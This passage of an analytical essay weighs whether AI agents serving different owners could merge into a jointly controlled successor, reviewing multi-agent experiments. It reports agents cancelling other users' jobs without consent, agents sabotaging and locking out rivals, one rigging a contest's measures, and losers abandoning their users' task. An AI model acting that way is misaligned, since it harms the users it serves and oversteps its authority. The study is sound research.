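This obstacle is serious, but it does not always prevent a merger. With a fair coin, the staple founder had a 0.44 chance of success, compared with 0.30 in a war. Suppose that whenever the coin picks staples, the owner overrules it and orders paperclips with probability c. The staple founder's chance falls to 0.44(1 − c), which is still above 0.30 if c is less than about 0.32, so the founder would merge if it believed the owner was that unlikely to overrule the coin.

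Two corrigible AIs with different owners could also build a successor that accepts corrections only when both owners agree, but then neither owner could stop it alone in an emergency. Alternatively, either owner could be able to shut it down alone, while changes to its goals would require both owners to agree. Each owner could then threaten a shutdown to get better terms, so the bargaining problem would remain, but between the human owners.

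### One agent for everyone or one each

No published experiment has let two AI systems hand everything to a joint successor. The closest evidence comes from language models that share resources on behalf of different people.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, which is a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models in four simulated settings:

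- Researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers want their changes to enter a shared program before a deadline, but the testing machines cannot check them all in time.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which must move routine patients to make room.
- A group places a joint food order or booking, and one member makes a specific request.

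The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. The budget and program figures are percentages of the best possible value. The clinic figures are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages | Team after the most successful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
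| Computing budget | 64 and 32 | 30 and 12 | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Shared program | 92 and 93 | 81 and 78 | 97 and 97 |
| Clinic | 84 and 74 | 71 and 65 | 95 and 92 |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator granted the member's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The computing teams and the group-order teams failed in different ways. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message had reached that agent's working context in only 47–67% of cases. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes, blocking the order until the agent had read its messages. In these reruns, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% in plain reruns.

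These results are weak evidence for merging, because the teams often matched or beat the coordinator once the researchers gave them a suitable leader or better instructions. Founders would have to agree on the leader or the instructions themselves, without outside researchers to supply them.

A group can also score well while one of its members loses. In the computing setting, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. A user whose job was cancelled might well have refused the arrangement.

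### A shared assistant is not a successor

The coordinator differs from a successor in ways that matter for Dai's question. The researchers appointed it and no user could refuse it, whereas founders can refuse a merger. It received every request in one place and did not have to bargain over whose request counted for more. The users also remained separate people with their own resources, while founders who complete a merger cannot take their resources back.

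A shared assistant is closer to an arbiter, though it was built by a company rather than its users, and that company's training determined most of its behaviour. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that most existing systems aim to satisfy one dominant user, whose instructions are the only source of authority. Such an assistant has no agreed way to weigh one user's interests against another's.

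### Mediators that language models choose

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) came closer to testing a jointly chosen arbiter. It had six language models play four games in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates. In one version, each model designed a mediator and the players voted on the designs. Each player could see the winning design, then either let that mediator move for it or make its own move.

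One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the merger game. A good mediator for this game works like the successor Dai proposed for founders that hand over one at a time. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player that delegates alone, so a player never loses by delegating.

Without a mechanism, the models achieved only 7% of the possible gain from cooperation, averaged over the four games. They achieved 70% with mediators and 80% with contracts, under which players could agree to pay one another for particular moves. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. The share of the gain achieved then rose to 100% with mediators and fell to 2% without a mechanism. The weaker models, which had often failed to delegate to mediators even when it was in their interest,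 became rarer.

The models could therefore design a mediator that suited them all and choose to use it. But the experiment avoided the difficulty that neural networks pose for a merger, which is that their goals are not written down. The researchers gave the models their payoffs as numbers and told them to maximise their own points. The mediator was also certain to follow its published plan, and it controlled only one move in a game.

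Language models can also write programs that act for them and that other agents can read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models play a repeated version of the program game. Each writes its program in Python and can rewrite it after seeing the results. Founders that cannot read each other's networks might likewise build a successor from a program that both can read. They would still have to express their goals in that program, which is easy when the goal is to score points in a game but much harder when nobody has written the goals down.

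The researchers supplied the procedure in both of these experiments, but the agents in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) had to find their own. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Every model tested began sabotaging its rivals. Most of the 120 runs per model ended by force or without a settlement for the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, while 98% ended in a truce for the newer Mythos 5, though in some runs one agent had first locked the others out.

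In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest over which version of the software performed best. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, so choosing the procedure became part of the conflict. The losers nevertheless accepted the result and gave up the task their users had set, although those users had not agreed to the contest. A founder that cared only about its original goal would have had no reason to do this without enforcement, but these agents treated their instructions as something they could set aside.
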